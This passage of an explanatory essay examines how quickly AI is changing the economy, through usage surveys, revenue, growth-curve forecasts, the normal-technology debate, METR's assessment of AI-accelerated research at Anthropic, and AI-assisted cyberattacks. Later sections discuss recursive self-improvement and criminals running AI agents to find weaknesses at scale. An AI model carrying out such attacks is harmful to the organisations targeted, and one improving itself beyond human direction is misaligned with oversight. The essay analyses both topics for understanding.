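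That is about 0.3% of American GDP in 2024, which is large for a new product but small relative to the economy. The true value could well be lower. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and $98 is nearly five times the $20 monthly price of a standard ChatGPT subscription, which most users choose not to buy. The value could also be higher by now, because there are more users and the models have improved.

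The $97 billion measures what users gain from AI beyond what they pay, a kind of benefit that GDP leaves out for everything people buy. Someone who would pay $1,000 a year for tap water but gets it for $300 gains $700 that national accounts don't include. The estimate is a good reason to think that AI has made people better off by more than GDP shows, but it doesn't show that official figures have missed a surge in what companies produce.

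Changes in quality cause a different problem. If a translator uses AI to catch more mistakes but charges the same price for the same number of pages, measured output stays the same. If an accountant uses it to do the same tax return in half the time and halves the price, statisticians will record a fall in output unless they recognise that the service became cheaper. This is easier with standard goods, such as a litre of milk, than with legal advice or software.

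Software is also hard to measure because many companies write it for their own use. This software has no price, so statisticians value it by what it cost to produce. A bank whose programmers use AI to write the same program at half the cost would appear to have invested half as much. Software development has changed more than any other field, so this method could miss the largest gains.

Official productivity figures also leave out much of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its main measure excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households, and covers about 76% of GDP. If AI helps public school teachers prepare lessons or a nonprofit hospital treat more patients, this measure does not change.

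Intangible investment can also hide gains for a time, as in the productivity J-curve, though the size of this effect for AI is unknown. A gain of 1% in American output is worth about $300 billion a year, so a hidden gain of 5% would mean that about $1.5 trillion a year in better services, new procedures and uncounted software was missing from the statistics. That would be a lot for a technology that assists 6.3% of work hours and that most executives say has not yet affected their firms. Together, the measurement problems could plausibly hide a gain of about one percentage point, which would still matter because it is about as large as the gains researchers are trying to detect.

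### What customers pay for AI

AI companies' revenue is a separate indicator of integration, because customers who depend on a product usually pay for it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to 12 months) of more than $30 billion. Together, that is about $54 billion a year from customers worldwide, equal to less than 0.2% of American GDP and about 0.05% of world GDP.

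Those figures are more than half a year old, and revenue has been growing fast. Anthropic's more than tripled in a few months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. But even if the two companies' combined revenue had quadrupled since the spring, it would equal only about 0.7% of American GDP. If each of the 100 million people who paid for ChatGPT in December 2026 spent $20 a month, their subscriptions would total $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of GDP.

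Low revenue is weak evidence that AI is of little use, because revenue can be much smaller than the value customers receive. If a $20 monthly subscription really saves a worker two hours a week, the worker gains time worth far more than $20 a month. Competition keeps prices down, and AI companies sell some services at a loss to attract users. The revenue figure also leaves out what people pay Google, Microsoft and other suppliers.

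Revenue growth is more informative than the level of revenue. Time saved by American workers rose by about half over 18 months, while Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in much less time. Part of the difference comes from customers in other countries and from businesses switching suppliers. The rest most likely comes from some customers using AI far more heavily than before, especially through agents, whose unsupervised work hardly appears in surveys of the hours people work with AI.

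Heavy spending is still unusual, though. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, and the median firm size was 118 employees. This suggests that a typical firm plans to spend about $300 per employee, although the two medians may come from different firms. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, and where AI now writes most of the code, was spending at an annual rate of more than $10,000 per developer on just one of its main AI tools. Most firms' budgets are closer to the cost of a subscription for every employee than to that company's spending.

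## What the record implies for sudden-impact scenarios

If sign-up surges mostly lead to shallow use, AI may change the economy slowly even while it improves quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this view. Narayanan based his lecture slides on it. He and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to other major technologies, such as electricity or the internet.

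Applied to sign-up surges, the argument has three premises:

1. Past surges consisted mostly of shallow use.
2. Companies can deepen their use of AI only as fast as they can change how they work.
3. This limit will also hold for much more capable AI.

The argument does not require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

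### Testing the case for gradual impact

There is strong evidence that past surges were shallow. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, partly because it compares ChatGPT with products that had reasons to grow slowly. Social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify at first admitted people only by invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. ChatGPT also reached that number in two months, which is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. High adoption figures can mislead even within a profession. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

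Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing on what happens after a surge. They note that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year, once it had run out of curious early users. But in 2025 it gained roughly 50 million weekly users a month, about the pace UBS estimated for its first two months. They also call Threads "something of a dud", although it had passed 400 million monthly users the month before they wrote this. However, neither point addresses depth of use, which is what the premise is about. The American survey supports them on depth, since the average user's share of assisted hours barely rose between late 2024 and mid-2026.

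Companies can change only so fast, but the limit varies enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor's extreme case is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show radiology growing for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a skill that explains why radiologists are still needed. By contrast, the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output had AI writing most of its code within a year. That change needed an order from one executive, whereas changing air traffic control requires many organisations to agree. The average rate of change across the economy can therefore stay low while some industries change very fast.

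Faster work may also bring society little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains, so the steps that AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks. In law, competition can cancel out the remaining gains. If two opposing firms both work faster and each files twice as many documents, the dispute may end no sooner.

The disagreement about sudden impact is mostly about whether the limit will hold for more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems and better technical design cannot remove them. For example, a better model does not change the law on who pays for its mistakes. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

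Past data cannot settle this, because they come from weaker systems than those in sudden-impact scenarios. The indirect evidence is mixed. Models improved a great deal between late 2024 and mid-2026 without making the average worker's use much deeper, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But programmers' gains from agents grew, probably mainly because the models improved, and AI can now do some of the work of connecting a company's systems.

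Forecasts of a technology can be more accurate than forecasts of its effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the sudden-impact scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and so far the figures on working hours fit that expectation well. However, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress in AI research is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

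Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems start improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop. If it is wrong, they expect it to be completely wrong rather than slightly. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect gradual change from systems like today's, but a weaker reason to rule out sudden change from much more capable ones.

### AI that joins a company like a new employee

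The main argument for a jump comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks that to get value from models like those of 2024, companies must do a great deal of tedious work, changing their procedures and building software around each model's weaknesses. They would have to do far less for a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that reads shared documents, joins video calls, messages colleagues and works on a project alone for weeks.

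Such an agent might arrive before companies had finished adapting to weaker AI systems. Its economic value could then jump, because companies would skip that adaptation and put the agent to work. Aschenbrenner compares this to a sonic boom, but he calls the scenario only plausible and describes the jump as "somewhat discontinuous".

In the invoice office, an AI clerk of this kind would open the same database as a human clerk and email the same suppliers, so nobody would have to redesign the process first. This is a serious objection to the case for gradual impact, because many of the delays described earlier come from companies reshaping their work to fit a tool.

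Half of Aschenbrenner's condition already holds, since companies have clearly not absorbed the systems they have. Whether the other half will soon hold is less clear. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). But agents that need help with more than half of such tasks would still need a supervisor nearby.

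Even a much more reliable AI clerk would need some of the things a new employee needs. Someone must give it a login and decide how much it may pay out. It must learn which suppliers have special terms, and if only the supervisor knows, the supervisor must find time to explain. The office must also decide who bears the loss if the AI clerk pays a fraudster.

Some parts of integration would go faster with AI clerks than with human ones. Once one AI clerk had learned an office's exceptions, the office could copy that knowledge to ten others. A good record at one company would also reassure the next, because both would be using the same model, while a human clerk's references cover only that clerk. Trust could therefore spread through an industry within months. A serious failure could spread distrust just as fast, since every customer's copy of the model would have the same flaw.

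A supervisor who can approve only 100 invoices a day would limit an office to that number, however many AI clerks it had. AI could remove this bottleneck by doing the supervisor's job too, but only if the owners let software approve payments. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation and social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. A jump is therefore most plausible in office work that people can already do remotely, at companies whose managers are willing to give AI authority.

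A jump could show up in the statistics without being extreme. Suppose that within a year, the number of American workers using AI each week doubled and each used it for twice as many hours, while the time saved per hour of use stayed the same. AI would then assist about 25% of all work hours and save nearly 9% of them. The conversion that gave an output gain of 1.8% for mid-2026 would now give about 7.2%. That increase of 5.4 percentage points in one year is more than twice the recent annual growth in American productivity.

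### A better model for a billion existing accounts

OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT accounts overnight, as it did in August 2025 with GPT-5, so ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would not have to sign up again to get a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor report that GPT-5's automatic switching dramatically increased the use of reasoning models.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a new ability available to users, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. The first home users had years to learn to use the internet, because computers were expensive and many people first tried it at work or at a friend's house. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion feel much faster but has probably made it only slightly faster.

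The adoption record may understate what an automatic upgrade can do. If someone already asks ChatGPT for medical advice every week, a better model improves that advice without any change of habit. Similarly, a company that has built a model into its fraud checks can switch to a new version after some testing. Existing users can therefore gain suddenly in the tasks they already give to AI, though the gain is limited if they give it few tasks or if the old model already did them well.

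A remote worker would need access to an employer's payment system, and an upgrade cannot give a personal account that access. Computing power is another limit. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users used AI as heavily as the median researcher, their use would cost $240 billion a day, or $60 trillion over 250 working days, about twice American GDP.

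List prices are higher than the cost of running the models, and prices usually fall. But even at a hundredth of the list price, the bill would be $600 billion a year, about 11 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A billion people could start getting better answers on the same day, but AI companies would need far more data centres before many of them could each have a full-time AI worker.

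### How forecasts depend on the assumed curve

AI assisted 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest in the series. Forecasters can extend this rise in very different ways. On a straight line, the share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year:

h = 6.3 + 1.47t

Here h is the percentage of work hours assisted and t is the number of years after the second quarter of 2026. The 1.47 comes from dividing the rise of 2.2 points by 1.5 years. At constant percentage growth, the share is instead multiplied by the same factor each year:

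h = 6.3 × 1.33^t

An S-curve grows at a nearly constant percentage rate at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The table shows what each curve gives when fitted to the same two values.

| Assumed curve | Hours assisted, Q4 2030 | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12.9% | 29.8 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 60% | 19.5% | 12.0 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 20.7% | 8.9 |
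| Constant percentage growth | 22.9% | 7.2 |

AI would assist half of all work hours in 2033 if its share grows at a constant percentage rate, in 2056 if it grows linearly, and never if it levels off below 50%. The expert panel's median forecast of 18% by 2030 falls between the linear projection and the other curves.

The starting date also matters, but less than the choice of growth curve. If the FRED Blog's 4.1% were for the third quarter of 2024 instead of the fourth, linear growth would take about 35 years and constant percentage growth would take 8.4 years.

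The next few surveys will not show which curve is right. For the second quarter of 2027, the straight line gives 7.8% and constant percentage growth gives 8.4%, a difference that sampling error could hide. A year later, the gap would be about two percentage points.

None of these curves is a prediction, because two values are not enough to identify what is causing the growth. Most of the growth so far has come from additional users. The average user works with AI for about 16% of their hours, so if every American worker used AI that much, the AI-assisted share of all work hours would be about 16%. Constant percentage growth would reach that level in the autumn of 2029, and the straight line in early 2033. After that, the share could rise only if people used AI for more of their hours, which has happened only a little so far. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, the average user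 works with AI for only 19.5% of their hours.

The share might also never reach 50% in an economy that AI had transformed, because the survey doesn't count work that AI has taken over completely.

Revenue has followed a much steeper curve. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the economic value from AI models would grow tenfold every year or two, or between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year. If revenue is a fair guide to value, his prediction has been right so far.

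But if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $54 billion a year in the spring of 2026, kept growing 4.7-fold every year, it would equal the whole of American GDP in about four years. Growth must slow well before then, unless GDP itself rises enormously. Still, a forecaster who looks only at average hours could miss a sudden change that began with a minority of heavy-spending companies.

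### AI research inside AI companies

AI could also have sudden effects without wide adoption. The most important case is AI research. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could keep accelerating. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner thinks automating AI research would be enough to start it, even if AI could not yet do most other jobs. The work needs computers rather than factories or hospitals, and a few companies employ the people who do it. He expects automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

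The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, it examined Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

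The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

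Observers drew very different conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, and notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company whose progress seems to be accelerating. According to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them.

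The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies output per researcher more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. By Amdahl's law, coding eight times as fast would double a researcher's output only if coding had taken at least 57% of their working time.

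OpenAI's reports also describe fast but uneven progress. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but failed in 75% of attempts to write code for running finished models. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The report sets March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

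Slow integration elsewhere in the economy is weak evidence against AI speeding up AI research. If 10,000 American AI researchers used AI in every working hour, they would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the share of hours in which the country's roughly 160 million workers use AI. A national survey of AI use would look the same whether or not their research was speeding up. AI companies also face few of the usual delays in adopting AI, since they build the tools, know them well and can reorganise their own work.

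Slow integration could still hold back AI research indirectly. AI companies need customers' money to pay for computing power, so research would suffer if businesses stopped spending more. This has not happened so far, as AI companies' revenue is growing fast. Narayanan argues that slow integration could also hold back progress because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn from use in the real world, as self-driving cars did over decades. Real-world use may matter less for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, than for running a hospital ward.

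In *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI speeds up AI development but does not expect a sudden takeoff. He made this argument in March, before METR published its findings, and on the present evidence he could still be right. Doubling the pace of progress is a large effect, but it does not show that each improvement will make the next one come faster, or how soon a better model would change work outside AI companies. If companies kept integrating AI at the same speed while models improved twice as fast, the immediate result would be a larger capability overhang.

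### Harm by a small number of users

Cyberattacks are a clearer case of an effect that needs few users. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining AI agents with software that security teams designed to test their own defences. The attackers run these tools on cheap open models or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

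According to the NCSC, the agents exploit known kinds of weakness with tools that a typical attacker already had. But they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Suppose 1% of organisations have left a password where outsiders can find it. A gang that can check 100 organisations by hand will find about one of them. If agents let the same gang check 10,000, it will find about 100. The number of victims could therefore rise a hundredfold with no change in the number of AI users.

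The rise in cyberattacks seems to have been sudden, though its size is unknown because the agency gave no count. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the agency presented its annual report on November 3, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the agency warned of a rise that had begun in September. Victims often discover and report attacks late, which may explain the difference. Some of the rise could also reflect organisations noticing a larger share of attacks, since the present tools are easy to detect.

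The agents' abilities are still growing. On December 1, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC titled its own post on the result *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

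The number of businesses that use AI is almost no guide to how much harm attackers can do with it. Attackers don't need approval from a legal department, and they can accept mistakes that would ruin an invoice office, because an AI agent that fails to break into 99 companies can move on to the next.

Slow integration matters much more for the defenders. The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That requires an organisation to find its forgotten passwords, update old systems and persuade departments to accept interruptions, and this work meets the same obstacles as other changes to company processes. AI helps defenders too. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. But a fix doesn't protect an organisation until someone installs it, and attackers can use the delay. David Chismon,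 a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

These attacks are evidence against the broader claim that society will have years to adjust to each new AI ability because companies adopt it slowly, though they don't suggest that AI is about to transform the economy.

### Time to prepare, or a larger jump later

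A growing capability overhang can look reassuring or dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor see the delay between invention and use as helpful. Most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, so a long delay gives companies, courts and governments many chances to intervene. For example, a hospital can test a system on old cases, and a regulator can learn from the first hospitals to use it before others follow.

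Aschenbrenner's argument implies the opposite. The larger the gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for, the more value a system that is easy to put to work could add. On this view, years of flat productivity figures could come just before a jump, and people who took those figures as a sign of safety would be unprepared.

Which view is right depends largely on whether companies face separate obstacles or the same one. Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own messy records and reluctant managers, and a tenth of them overcome these problems each year. The overhang then shrinks gradually, no matter how good the models become. If all 1,000 are instead waiting for the same thing, such as an insurer willing to cover AI's mistakes or a model that rarely makes any, they could all begin in the same quarter.

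The evidence so far mostly suggests that companies face separate obstacles to benefiting from AI. Businesses have adopted AI at about the pace they planned, and companies with the same technology have taken anywhere from weeks to years to transform similar work. But some obstacles are shared. Gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after a single new model came out, and when electricity became cheap, American factories achieved in one decade the productivity gains they had largely missed over the previous three. A similar release of delayed gains from AI would be sudden by the standards of economic history, but far slower than in scenarios where the economy changes within months.

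Narayanan does not think a larger gap is always safer. In his slides, he warns that trying to keep powerful AI in few hands makes shocks more sudden when they occur, and he recommends spreading its use and strengthening institutions. Gradual use reveals problems while they are small, but it also makes companies more dependent on AI and gives them more systems to protect.

Delay helps only if people use it to prepare. A company that spends two years cleaning up its records and deciding who may approve an AI system's work will be able to adopt a better model quickly and with fewer accidents. If it waits instead, it will face the same work later, possibly under pressure from competitors that have already done it. The delay gives little extra time to prepare for cyberattacks, because attackers can start using a new model as soon as they get access to it.
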